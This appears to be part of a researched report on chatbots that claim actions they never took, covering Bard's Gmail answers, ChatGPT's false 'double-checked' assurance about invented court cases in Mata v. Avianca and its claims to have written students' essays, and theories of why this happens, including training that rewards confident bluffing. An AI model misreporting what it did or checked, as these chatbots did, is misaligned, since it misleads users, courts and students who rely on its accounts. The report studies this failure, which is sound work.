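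The request made a false answer more likely. If Bard could use only five emails at a time, it could not analyse all of Roose's Gmail. To be accurate, Bard would have had to say so, or at least say how few messages it had read. The request also assumed that the inbox contained evidence of psychological problems, much as The Verge's tester had assumed that Bing Chat might have watched developers. A sentence about fear of failure suited the request regardless of who had written it.

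Business Insider India's *I tried Google's new Bard Extensions feature* reported that a Google spokesperson had told The New York Times that Extensions were mostly limited to retrieving and summarising information, not analysing it. That explains part of Roose's result, since he had asked for analysis. But Bard also failed to summarise the newsletter correctly, misstating what a message said and who had written it. Marketing AI Institute's *Google Releases Bard Extensions, But New Features Fall Flat* reported that Roose's column credited Bard with some successes on simple tasks but called the overall result "a bit of a mess".

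### Counting a wife's emails

Paul King, who runs the technology site Pocketables, asked Bard much plainer questions and stressed that he was not trying to trick it. He described the results on the site in *Bard gets major upgrade as a personal assistant* (2023).

Bard failed in some way at each of the first five things King asked it to do. He then asked how many emails his wife had sent him. Bard replied that it could not find any, but displayed five emails in the same answer. Two were from her and a third mentioned her. The others were a message from a phone company and a notification about a blog comment whose author had mentioned his own wife. King concluded that Bard had simply searched for the word "wife".

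When King gave Bard the sender's name, Bard said she had sent five emails and listed five, dated between June 2020 and March 2023. King counted seven from the previous month alone. He then gave Bard her exact address, and Bard still said five, while Gmail's own search found more than fifty.

The limit described by pnote.eu would explain why the number never changed. If a search returns at most five emails and the model counts what it receives, then:

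number reported = the smaller of the true number and 5

Bard would then be counting the search results accurately and presenting the total as a count of the inbox. This is an inference from two people's tests, but it fits King's results better than random invention does, since random numbers would probably have varied.

The limit might also explain a result that the journalist Casey Newton reported in his newsletter, Platformer. In *How Google taught AI to doubt itself*, Newton described asking Bard for the oldest email in his 20 years of correspondence with a friend. Bard showed him one from 2021. Finding the oldest message requires sorting the whole correspondence by date, and a handful of search results might not include it.

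King's last test was harder to interpret. Bard had planned a route for an electric car from Nashville to New York, and King asked whether he knew anyone near the charging stops. Bard named two people in Knoxville whom King had never heard of. He could not tell whether Bard had invented them or they were marketing contacts who had once emailed him.

### Why a misreported result is harder to catch

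After Google connected Bard to Gmail, people could no longer disprove its claim to have read someone's inbox by pointing out that it had no access to email. Bard had searched Roose's email, and the error in its answer could be found only by checking the answer against the messages.

Bard's answers also mixed false claims with true ones. Roose did have the newsletter, and King's wife had sent some of the emails on the list. A list of sources below an answer is good evidence of a search, but it does not show that the model read the results correctly. TechTarget quoted McKeon-White, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, as saying that users usually complained that Bard had "pulled the wrong email" or had drawn the wrong conclusion from the right one. A user can spot the first error from the list, but has to open the email to find the second.

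Users can test an invented quotation fairly easily by searching Gmail for the exact words and checking who wrote them. Omissions are harder to detect, because an answer based on five emails doesn't show what was in the sixth, and people ask for summaries to avoid reading everything. King discovered the wrong count only because he checked it against Gmail.

Roose was also likely to notice a mistake, because he could remember whether he had told anyone he was afraid of failing. Someone who asked about a hotel price or a delivery date from two years earlier would have had much less to check the answer against.

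Bard sometimes made the opposite mistake and failed to use tools it had. A reviewer for VentureBeat asked it to summarise a document from Google Docs, and it replied that it did not have enough information. When the reviewer asked for cheap flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles, Bard drafted an email explaining how to search Google Flights by hand. Such replies waste users' time but don't mislead them about their own email.

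### Emails and reminders

None of these reviews describes Bard claiming to have sent an email or set a reminder, so there is no solid, dated case comparable to Bing Chat's offer of a PowerPoint file. This is weak evidence that Bard never made such a claim, because the reviewers mostly asked it to find things. Pinsky described the extensions as able to "find and show" information, which does not include sending or scheduling anything.

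Some technology writers also exaggerated what Bard could do. Pocketables wrote that the new Bard could set calendar events, and Business Insider India wrote that users could ask it to book flights and hotels. Google's announcement did not list Google Calendar among the connected services, and it described looking up flights and hotels but not booking them. If technology writers misunderstood what the product could do, ordinary users had little chance of recognising a similar claim from Bard as false.

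### Google's explanation and changes

Google's public guide to the chatbot, *An overview of Bard*, attributed false answers to next-word prediction and gave "misrepresenting how it was trained" as an example. This closely fits Crawford's exchange and agrees with Willison's argument. The guide also said that Google had written guidelines on how Bard should represent itself and had deliberately limited how much of a conversation Bard could take into account. Neither measure would have helped Crawford much. Such guidelines do not supply a list of training sources, and she had asked a single short question, so the false answer could not have resulted from a long conversation.

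On 10 April 2023, Google started a public log of changes to Bard. 9to5Google's *Google Bard gets ‘Experiment updates’ changelog* (2023) compared the log to OpenAI's practice of numbering its models. The log showed when Google said it had changed Bard, but not whether Bard had stopped giving a particular false answer.

A feature for checking Bard's answers arrived on the same day as Extensions. When a user clicked the "G" button below an answer, Bard searched the web for each statement it could evaluate. It highlighted a statement in green if it found support, and in brown if it found contradictory information or nothing relevant. Newton tried it on an answer about the band Radiohead, and it correctly flagged a claim that they had won nine Brit Awards.

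Newton and Spyscape's *Barder Than You Think* both noted that the button did not appear on answers that used Extensions. It would have helped little there, because the web does not contain a user's private email. On other answers, the button looked for evidence after Bard had finished writing. Google's *Introducing Bard’s most capable model yet* warned that the links did not imply that those sources had informed the original answer.

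Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, responded to Roose's findings by saying that Extensions were experimental and that this was only the first version. Google's next change to the Gmail feature, dated 23 October, let Bard summarise more emails at a time, according to 9to5Google's *Bard update adds better email summarization and image sharing* (2023). Google said it had also improved how Bard recognised requests for the latest messages. Neowin's *Google updates Bard AI with new email summary improvements and more* quoted Google calling this "a small step". The update addressed the sort of problem King had met, where Bard drew on too few emails and missed the recent ones. Google did not mention invented emails in its note. It replaced the underlying model with Gemini Pro on 6 December, according to the product timeline *Google Bard*.

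Google has since changed its policy on the question Crawford raised. In a September 2023 post, Pinsky promised that Google would not use content from Gmail, Docs and Drive to train the Bard model. Google amended that post on 16 October 2026. Google can now use some data from users' Workspace apps to train generative AI models if they choose to connect those apps to certain other Google services, depending on their settings. Earlier in 2026, a spokesperson had told Information Age that Google did not use personal content from Gmail's Gemini features to train its "foundational models". The two statements may be compatible, since they concern different features. A Google chatbot that gave Bard's 2023 answer today might be partly right, but users would have to read Google's policy to find out.

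## ChatGPT says it checked its sources and wrote students' essays

In spring 2023, ChatGPT told a New York lawyer that it had double-checked a court decision it had invented. The lawyer filed his exchanges with ChatGPT in federal court and answered questions about them under oath. In May, according to a Texas university instructor, ChatGPT claimed to have written all of his students' final essays, which put their grades in doubt. Nobody has published the instructor's conversations, so the main evidence of what ChatGPT told him is his own email to the class.

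### The invented decisions in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a 2019 flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year limit set by an international treaty, the Montreal Convention. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused that limit.

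Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how one of those lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did the research. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was a "super search engine".

Castel quoted Schwartz's requests from the chat history filed with the court. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). It did so without citing any cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", which assumed that suitable decisions existed. Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

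Schwartz also asked for the decisions themselves. In a sworn declaration, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he stated that ChatGPT gave him a "brief excerpt" each time. The word "excerpt" implied that ChatGPT had a longer original, and Schwartz assumed the program was picking out the passages relevant to his search.

His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the resulting brief without reading any of the cases it cited.

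| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | LoDuca files the brief citing the invented decisions |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers reply that they cannot find most of the cases |
| 11 and 12 April | Castel orders LoDuca to produce copies |
| 25 April | LoDuca files excerpts, six of them written by ChatGPT |
| 4 May | Castel orders LoDuca to explain why he should not be penalised |
| 25 May | Schwartz admits using ChatGPT and files screenshots of its assurances |
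| 6 June | Schwartz files his research chat and a second explanation |
| 8 June | Castel questions both lawyers in court |
| 22 June | Castel imposes a $5,000 penalty |

### "Upon double-checking"

The screenshots from 25 May contain three short questions, which Willison (2023) transcribed with their answers in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. Schwartz asked "Is varghese a real case", referring to *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the invented decision his argument relied on most. ChatGPT said it was real and gave the citation.

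He then asked "What is your source". ChatGPT apologised for "the confusion earlier" and said that, "upon double-checking", it had found that the case did exist and that legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis contained the decision.

Finally, Schwartz asked "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT replied, "No, the other cases I provided are real", and again named the two databases.

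ChatGPT had no connection to either database. Schwartz may have asked these questions after paying subscribers got the browser on 12 May, but Willison's transcription includes no list of visited sites. Even with the browser, ChatGPT could not have logged in to a subscription database, because the browser could not submit forms.

ChatGPT's answer is further evidence that it checked nothing, because a real search would not have found the case. Castel wrote in his order of 4 May, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that neither Westlaw nor Lexis had it. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided the case found no party named Varghese in the court's electronic records, which began in 2010. Schwartz had accidentally repeated Willison's experiment, using an invented case instead of invented web addresses.

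The text of the decision should also have raised doubts. It began as a claim over the death of a man named Varghese, then became a complaint by a different Varghese who had been refused a seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called the decision's legal analysis "gibberish".

### How the questions invited the answers

Willison pointed out that people often answer "are you sure you are right?" with "yes, I double-checked". He suspected that the training text contained many such exchanges, so ChatGPT had produced a likely reply without doing what it described. ChatGPT's apology fits his explanation. Its previous answer in the screenshots was a plain yes, with no confusion to apologise for, but such apologies are common in conversations where someone has made a mistake and gone back to check.

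The question "What is your source" also assumed that there was a source. ChatGPT had generated the citation itself, but naming two well-known databases fitted the question better than saying so.

A tendency to agree with the user does not explain all three answers. When Schwartz asked whether the other cases were fake, ChatGPT stood by what it had already written instead of answering yes. The conversation's title, "Tolling Montreal Convention Statute", suggests that Schwartz asked his questions in a chat he had used for research. If so, the invented cases were part of the text from which ChatGPT predicted its replies.

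On 27 May, Willison asked the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT for a complete summary of the Varghese case. Sometimes it wrote a realistic fake, and sometimes it apologised and said it "couldn't find any information or details about the case". The second reply was less likely to mislead a lawyer, but it still implied that ChatGPT had searched for the case, which it had not.

### Whether the false assurance caused the false filing

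The lawyers may not have relied on ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked when they filed the invented cases. In his affidavit of 25 May, Schwartz wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that he had asked before at least one of the filings. On 6 June, he stated that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already "highly suspected" that Varghese was not real. If so, the answer could not have caused either filing. Castel noted that Schwartz had not said when he asked the questions, and he treated the conflicting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

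By Schwartz's account, his belief that ChatGPT was a search engine misled him more. He had been unable to find the full Varghese decision, and Avianca's lawyers had reported that they could not find it either. He testified that he thought "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere", and that the decision might be unpublished or hard to get. He would have had much less reason to think so if he had known that ChatGPT could not search. Frederick Riehl made a similar mistake that May, when he suspected that ChatGPT had found a lawsuit in files closed to the public.

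Fortune (2023) reported that the lawyers blamed ChatGPT at the hearing for tricking them. Castel did not accept this excuse. He found that both men had acted in bad faith, Schwartz partly by keeping quiet about his failed search for Varghese. LoDuca had sworn to statements he had not checked and, to get more time, had falsely told the court he was on vacation.

Castel wrote that lawyers could properly use a reliable AI tool, and that the record would have looked "quite different" if these lawyers had promptly admitted what had happened. The two lawyers and their firm were jointly responsible for the $5,000 penalty and had to send the ruling to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of a decision. The ruling required nothing of OpenAI, which was not a party to the case.

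This record is much stronger than an anonymous screenshot. Schwartz submitted the exchanges in sworn statements, the judge questioned him about his use of ChatGPT, and the court independently established that the cases did not exist. But the screenshots came from Schwartz, who had an interest in showing that ChatGPT had misled him. In Riehl's case, OpenAI relied on the conversation logs, so the wording of that exchange is at least as well established.

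### The essays at Texas A&M University–Commerce

On 15 May 2023, an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce emailed students about their final assignments. NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023) quoted him as writing that he pasted their work into ChatGPT, which "will tell me if the program generated the content". He said he had tested each paper twice and that ChatGPT had claimed to have written every one.

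The email concerned the last three essays of the semester, according to Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students* (2023). The Washington Post, which obtained a copy, reported that everyone in the course would receive an "X", for incomplete, and that students flagged for cheating "received a 0". The instructor offered a replacement assignment. Some of the students had attended their graduation ceremony the previous weekend.

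A Reddit post that made the email famous claimed that he had failed the whole class and kept the students from graduating. Texas A&M University-Commerce denied this in a statement. It confirmed that some students had received a temporary "X" while they and the instructor worked out whether they had used AI. Several had since been cleared and received their grades, and several others had chosen to complete the new assignment. The Washington Post reported that the university was holding the latter group's diplomas until they finished it.

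One student admitted using ChatGPT in the course, though the university did not say for which assignment. Others offered evidence that they had written their own work. One senior showed the instructor the timestamps Google Docs recorded as she wrote. The local public radio station, KETR, reported in *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) that the instructor had reversed his position by 19 May.

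The university confirmed that the email was genuine, which proves that the instructor made the accusation but doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote. Without his prompts and the replies, it is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT wrote that the essays were its work or only that they could be.

### Why ChatGPT could not recognise its own writing

ChatGPT could write essays, so "I wrote this" was not an impossible claim like "I emailed this", and it may have been true of some students' work. But ChatGPT's claim to know whether it had written an essay was false, because it had no tool for looking up what it had written for other people and so could not compare a student's essay with its earlier output. OpenAI's *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?* states that the chatbot has no "knowledge" of "what it generated".

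The day after the email, a Reddit user tried the instructor's method on the instructor's own writing. According to Rolling Stone, the user pasted in part of the instructor's doctoral dissertation on pig farming and asked whether ChatGPT might have written it. ChatGPT replied that the passage "could indeed have been generated by a language model like ChatGPT". That is true of almost any competent paragraph, but a teacher looking for cheating could easily read it as confirmation that ChatGPT wrote the passage.

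The user then asked the same question about the email to the class. This time ChatGPT replied, "Yes, I wrote the content you've shared." It also said that if someone had used it to help draft an email, "I wouldn't have a record of it." The second statement was correct, so ChatGPT had no basis for the first. The email was probably the instructor's own work, since it repeatedly misspells the chatbot's name as "Chat GTP".

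These are one user's tests, with one reported reply to each question. A better check uses text that ChatGPT cannot have written. Rolling Stone reported that, with little prodding, ChatGPT would claim to have written passages from *Crime and Punishment*, which Dostoevsky published in the 1860s.

The wording of the question probably contributed to these answers. "Did you write this?" suggests that ChatGPT is the author, but nothing in the message shows who wrote the text. ChatGPT usually wrote passages on request, so a claim of authorship was a plausible continuation. An instructor who asked this about every essay would repeat the suggestion each time.

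Testing each essay twice did not solve the problem. Suppose that ChatGPT wrote 10% of a class's essays. The probability that it wrote a particular essay, given that it says yes, is:

P(ChatGPT wrote it | yes) = 0.1 × a / (0.1 × a + 0.9 × b)

Here, *a* is the chance that ChatGPT answers yes for an essay it wrote, and *b* is the chance that it answers yes for an essay a student wrote. If ChatGPT cannot tell the difference, *a* and *b* are equal and the result is still 10%. A second yes does not change the result, for the same reason. If ChatGPT answers yes for every essay, an instructor who believes it will catch every student who cheated but also accuse every student who did not.

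### What OpenAI told educators

OpenAI released a separate program for detecting AI-written text in January 2023, warning that it was "not fully reliable". It withdrew the program in July because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023). The Texas instructor had asked the chatbot rather than using a program designed to classify text.

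OpenAI addressed his method in guidance for teachers, which it announced in *Teaching with AI* (2023) on 31 August 2023, three and a half months after the email. The announcement did not mention the Texas case. By early September, the guidance included a warning that ChatGPT's answers about whether text was AI-generated "have no basis in fact", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns teachers that ChatGPT cannot detect AI-generated content* (2023).

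The warning remains in OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, which also calls the answers "random". They seem to have been unrelated to the truth, but the instructor's results don't look as if yes and no were equally likely. If ChatGPT had said yes half the time, the chance of it claiming to have written even ten essays both times it was asked would have been about one in a million (0.5²⁰). If he reported the results accurately, the way he asked made yes much more likely than no.

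OpenAI suggested that teachers ask students to share links to their ChatGPT conversations. Unlike ChatGPT's answer about whether it wrote an essay, a link shows what the chatbot wrote for a student. But OpenAI had not yet introduced these links when the instructor sent his email. They also can't prove that a student didn't use ChatGPT, because the student can leave a conversation out. The Google Docs timestamps were more useful to students defending themselves, since they recorded the work as it happened.

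In late 2026, OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* still told users that ChatGPT "can't reliably determine" whether it wrote a text. The page also says that web search is now available by default, so a claim to have looked up a court case can be true. Users can check for links to the sources ChatGPT found.

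## Imitation, persona play or training: testing the explanations

Google attributed Bard's false answer about Gmail to next-word prediction. Microsoft blamed Bing Chat's strange replies on long conversations and the user's tone, while The Verge pointed to science fiction and leading questions. These explanations each covered a single product, but four broader ones could apply to every case. Chatbots may imitate people who could do the things described, or they may continue a character. Their later training may reward replies that only seem helpful, or they may lack reliable information about their own tools. The four explanations differ on when false claims would appear, whether a plain instruction would stop them, and whether they would appear without users asking for them.

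### Copying people who had sent the email

On the imitation account, a chatbot writes "I've sent it" because people usually write that after sending something, but the claim is false when the chatbot has no mailbox. Likewise, people who say they have opened a link or double-checked a fact have often actually done it. In his May 2023 article on the invented court cases, Willison explained ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked one of them as this kind of imitation.

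Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce what a human expert did. The essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* explains why a model trained this way sounds so sure of itself. If the expert had information that the model lacks, the model has to guess it and then act with the expert's confidence. It will also ask too few questions, because the expert had less need to ask. The essay warns that the model will "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened", so nothing signals the failure.

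Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, worked out the mathematics of a related problem at DeepMind, a year before ChatGPT's launch. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of these choices. Anyone who watches the expert open box 1 can work out where the prize is:

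P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1

Now the model has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 or box 2 with equal probability. If it then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it applies the same formula and becomes certain that it has found the prize, whichever box it picked. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written "do", which gives no information about where the prize already was:

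P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues called this mistake a self-delusion, in which a model takes its own actions as evidence about the world. They did not discuss email, but the same reasoning applies to it. In human writing, "I've sent it" is good evidence that an email exists, so the text that follows tends to assume one, for example by saying that it should arrive soon or may be in the spam folder. A chatbot that has written "I've sent it" predicts the rest of the conversation from the same association. This could be why Bing Chat offered Google Drive when a presentation was missing, instead of reconsidering whether the file existed.

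The problem shrinks when the model can observe the hidden fact. If the expert's records had included the prize's location, the model could have used it to choose correctly. Similarly, stating in the system prompt that the chatbot has no email account should help, provided the model gives that statement enough weight.

The imitation account therefore predicts that chatbots will falsely claim to have done things people often write about having done, such as sending files and checking sources. These claims should appear during ordinary work, at the point where a person would have done the thing. The account gives much less reason to expect a chatbot to claim that it spied on its makers, because few people seriously make such claims in writing.

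### Continuing a character

McGregor compared chatbots to improv comedians, who follow a rule known as "Yes. And..." by accepting whatever a partner has just made up and adding to it. A chatbot does something similar with its hidden instructions and the user's messages. McGregor wrote that if Microsoft's instructions had described Sydney as a one-armed German astronaut, the model would have combined what it had learned from text about astronauts, Germans and people with one arm.

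A chatbot's instructions can conflict with what the user asks for. Microsoft instructed Bing Chat to be helpful and positive, while Kevin Roose's questions encouraged it to show a dark hidden self. A separate safety program sometimes replaced Bing Chat's answer with a refusal. McGregor presumed that this refusal became part of the message history, which would have made further refusals more likely until Roose's later messages outweighed it.

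McGregor overstated one point in writing that a chatbot always selects the most likely output, since developers usually make the selection partly random.

Roose's conversation also contains two statements that are hard to reconcile. Early on, Bing Chat wrote that it could not see images or videos. Later, when Roose asked for funny stories about the people who had built it, Bing Chat wrote that an engineer named Alice had shown it a picture of a ruined cake and that a researcher named Bob had shown it a video of a prank. Microsoft is unlikely to have changed the model or its instructions mid-conversation, but the text of the conversation had changed and now called for anecdotes about friends.

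Roose objected that the names did not appear on the companies' websites. Bing Chat agreed that they were not real names but said its creators used them when chatting with it, extending the story to fit his objection much as an improviser would.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, gave a more careful version of the persona-play explanation. A hidden prompt typically describes a character, such as a helpful assistant, and the model produces what that character might say. The user's messages add to the description and can overwrite it. Unlike an actor with a script, the model starts with many possible characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

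They illustrated this with the game of 20 questions. A player asks ChatGPT to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, and gives up. ChatGPT then names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, ChatGPT will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. The film script that a chatbot reported on for several weeks was similar, in that each progress report fitted the earlier ones although no script existed.

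### Three ways to write something false

Shanahan and colleagues distinguished three kinds of false statement and proposed telling them apart by regenerating the reply:

- The model may simply make something up. Regenerating the reply should then produce widely varying answers.
- It may play an honest character who has wrong information. A model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final might name France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions. It should give nearly the same answer each time.
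- It may play a deceptive character. The answers might again be consistent in one conversation, but they should change with what each user knows. A model playing a dishonest car dealer would mislead one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on which fact the buyer was missing.

Making things up is the explanation that best fits ChatGPT's invented documents. Willison repeatedly asked about the fictitious Varghese case and sometimes got a realistic summary, sometimes an apology. Frederick Riehl and Mark Walters re-entered Riehl's questions the next day and did not get the same accusation.

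A bare claim like "I've sent it" is harder to classify because it contains little that could vary. To classify it, someone would need to regenerate the reply many times and count how often the claim recurred, separately from any details about the email. Nobody seems to have published such a count for the chatbots of 2022 and 2023.

The deceptive character explanation fits the email cases worst. A competent swindler prefers claims that the victim can't check, but Bing Chat offered a file whose absence the user would soon notice. Its later offer of Google Drive could be read as stalling, but an honest assistant would also suggest that after a failed delivery.

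If persona play explains a chatbot's false claims, they should suit its character, and two replies about complaints fit this pattern. ChatGPT, as a polite assistant might, promised Ralph Losey that it would pass his complaint to the relevant team, although it could not do so. In an exchange from November 2022, before Bing Chat's launch, a user named Gupta warned Sydney that its misbehaviour might be reported. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot allegedly answered, "You cannot report me to anyone," although it had no way to prevent a complaint. But the two products had different instructions and training, so persona is only one possible reason for the contrast.

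Shanahan and colleagues also focused on models before reinforcement learning and wrote that its effect on their account was unclear. ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard had all had further training, so the account may not fully apply to them. Later persona research has largely pursued a different question, treating persona play as a useful ability. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), for example, cites Shanahan and colleagues alongside studies that use language models to simulate people, including a 2025 study of political partisans' misperceptions. Success at simulating people would not show that persona play caused a false promise in 2023.

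### What trainers and raters reward

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, argued in an April 2023 talk that fine-tuning can teach a model to bluff. In his example, as described by The Decoder, a trainer writes a sample conversation that asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "Sci-Fi". If the model picked up that fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to use what it has learned. Another conversation asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and correctly answers *Solo*. If the pretraining text did not cover that film, the model learns to produce a confident title without any basis for one.

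Trainers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has already learned. In a note restating Schulman's argument, Goldberg (2023) explained that it would do no harm if the model only memorised the title *Solo*. But developers want the model to generalise from the examples, and from examples like this it learns to make up answers.

Reinforcement learning should help, because the model writes its own answers and the invented ones tend to score badly. Goldberg pointed out, however, that if a model never writes "I don't know", raters cannot reward that reply, so developers may have to supply some examples first. If they supply too many, the model may write it even when it could have answered.

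The argument concerns questions of fact rather than actions such as sending an email, but something similar could happen with actions. Suppose a trainer playing the assistant receives a link from the user, opens it in a browser and writes a good, accurate summary. A model with no browser would learn from this example to respond to a link with a summary. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training conversations, so outsiders cannot check whether they included examples like this.

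The raters are a second possible source of the problem. Schulman said in the talk that they may lack the information to verify a statement, and that the method depends on human approval, meaning "what's convincing, what sounds right". In an interview with Manke, a writer at UC Berkeley, he said the models are trained to produce a single message that wins high approval from a reader. "I've emailed it to you" is a short, pleasing message that a rater cannot check. DeepMind had already raised this concern about Sparrow's raters.

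According to The Decoder, the scores from OpenAI's reward model were also crude, because they predicted which of two answers was better without usefully measuring how much better. An otherwise excellent answer that ended with one false promise might therefore beat a duller one that was entirely true.

If training explains the false claims, they should appear where they please the reader and a rater could not check them. They should become more common when developers train on approval alone, and less common when raters look specifically for them. Telling the model plainly not to make such claims should work only as far as training has taught it to obey that instruction.

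### Grading that favours a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made a related argument about the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess has probability *p* of being right, then:

expected score for guessing = p

expected score for "I don't know" = 0

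When a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, guessing never scores worse than not answering, so a developer who optimises a model for such tests favours guessing. The remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

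This explanation does not apply directly to claims of action. If a chatbot has no email tool, "I've sent it" cannot be true, so a grader who checked would give the claim no advantage over an honest refusal. The claim can score better only when the grader judges the text alone, because the score then depends on how likely the reply is to *look* right. Test scores may have encouraged a general habit of attempting an answer, and that habit may have spread to requests for action, but Kalai and colleagues did not investigate this.

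They also argued that pretraining causes errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They compared writing sentences with the task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones, and derived a limit that is roughly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

Telling true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. A birthday can't be worked out from a person's name, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

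The question of whether a chatbot can send email has two possible answers, compared with 365 for a birthday, and people had written a great deal about what computer programs can do. The harder problem is that "I've sent it" can be true from one writer and false from another, so a model cannot tell whether the sentence is true without information about who is writing. Kalai and colleagues' figures for birthdays therefore do not provide an estimate of how often a chatbot should be expected to falsely claim an action.

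Vempala, a co-author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same title. The paper identifies a pressure towards guessing, but it can't show that this pressure produced any particular reply in 2023.

### Missing information about tools

The simplest explanation is that the model has no reliable information about what it is connected to. A GPT-3 user concluded this after waiting for an email, and Willison argued it at length after Bard said its training data included Gmail. He also objected to chatbots' use of "I" because it encourages people to ask chatbots about themselves.

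A model's lack of knowledge about its own abilities explains why nothing prevents it from making a false claim, but not why it makes one. A model with no information about its tools could just as easily deny having any. This explanation therefore predicts errors in both directions, and both occurred. ChatGPT implied that it could open a public link, while Bard failed to summarise a Google document even though Google had given it access to Docs. Shortly before inventing a news article, ChatGPT also said that it could not generate fiction.

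The account implies that if missing information is the only problem, supplying it in the instructions should largely solve the problem. In *Getting the ai to send me an email*, the forum member who recommended this for GPT-3 said the model "can be quite truthful" once told, but posted no transcript or count of successes.

| Explanation | When false claims should appear | Should a plain instruction stop them? | Should they appear unprompted? |
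|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Where a person would do something and report it | Often, if it makes clear that the writer lacks the tool | Yes, during ordinary tasks |
| Persona play | Where the claim suits the character | At first, but the conversation may override it | Yes for a helpful assistant, but lurid claims should need steering |
| Training signal | Where the claim pleases and raters cannot check it | Only if training has taught the model to obey it | Yes, especially as offers of help |
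| Missing self-knowledge | Where nobody has told the model about its tools, alongside false denials | Yes, in most cases | No clear prediction |

### The predictions against the cases

In the next table, "fits" means only that the explanation is consistent with the case. "Strong fit" means that it also accounts for a detail that the other explanations don't.

| Case | Imitation | Persona play | Training signal | Missing self-knowledge |
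|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 promises emails | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Fits |
| ChatGPT summarises an invented article | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| ChatGPT denies, then claims, that it can read a legal complaint | Fits | Fits | Fits | Poor fit |
| ChatGPT reports double-checking a court case | Strong fit | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Bing Chat offers to email a presentation | Fits | Fits | Fits | Poor fit if its instructions still ruled out email |
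| Bing Chat describes spying through webcams | Poor fit | Strong fit | Poor fit | Fits |
| Bard lists Gmail as training data | Poor fit | Fits | Unclear | Strong fit |
| ChatGPT claims authorship of students' essays | Poor fit | Fits | Unclear | Strong fit |

The entry for GPT-3 and training is unclear because OpenAI had begun offering versions of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, and the forum users did not say which version they used. DeepMind's baseline is more informative because it frequently broke the misinformation rules without any fine-tuning. If the rules it broke included the one against claiming actions, a model can make such claims without fine-tuning. But DeepMind also found that training on preference scores alone increased rule-breaking overall, so later training may still have made the problem worse.

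False claims appeared without provocation, as most of the explanations predict. Three users of Microsoft's forum complained that Bing Chat had told them about files they could not get, and none described trying to trick it. bwardmaf wrote about the emailed presentation in June 2023, and shawn_murphy about the song on 13 August. On 29 October, Gpttest (2023), in *Bing Chat links*, described asking for a presentation that Bing Chat said was ready to download, but the link was inactive. These complaints do not show how often this happened, but they show that the behaviour did not depend on a journalist asking for gossip.

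The webcam story differs because the tester had asked for something scandalous. Only persona play explains well why the claim took that form. Imitation could produce it only if the model was copying fictional characters, and the imitation account would then be a version of persona play.

The evidence on instructions mostly suggests that missing self-knowledge is not a complete explanation. Sydney's prompt ruled out email, and ChatGPT's may have stated that browsing was disabled, though neither instruction can be confirmed for the date of the false claims. Riehl's conversation is better evidence because the correct information was in the conversation itself. ChatGPT had just told him that it could not retrieve documents, yet it described the document when he sent the link again.

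The self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe doesn't explain that reversal by itself, since a model that took its own words as evidence should have kept refusing. Imitation might explain it, because people do retry links and find that they work. Training that rewarded giving in to a persistent user might also explain it. Riehl's logs record what ChatGPT wrote, which isn't enough to tell which of these influences was at work.

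### Thirty examples from OpenAI

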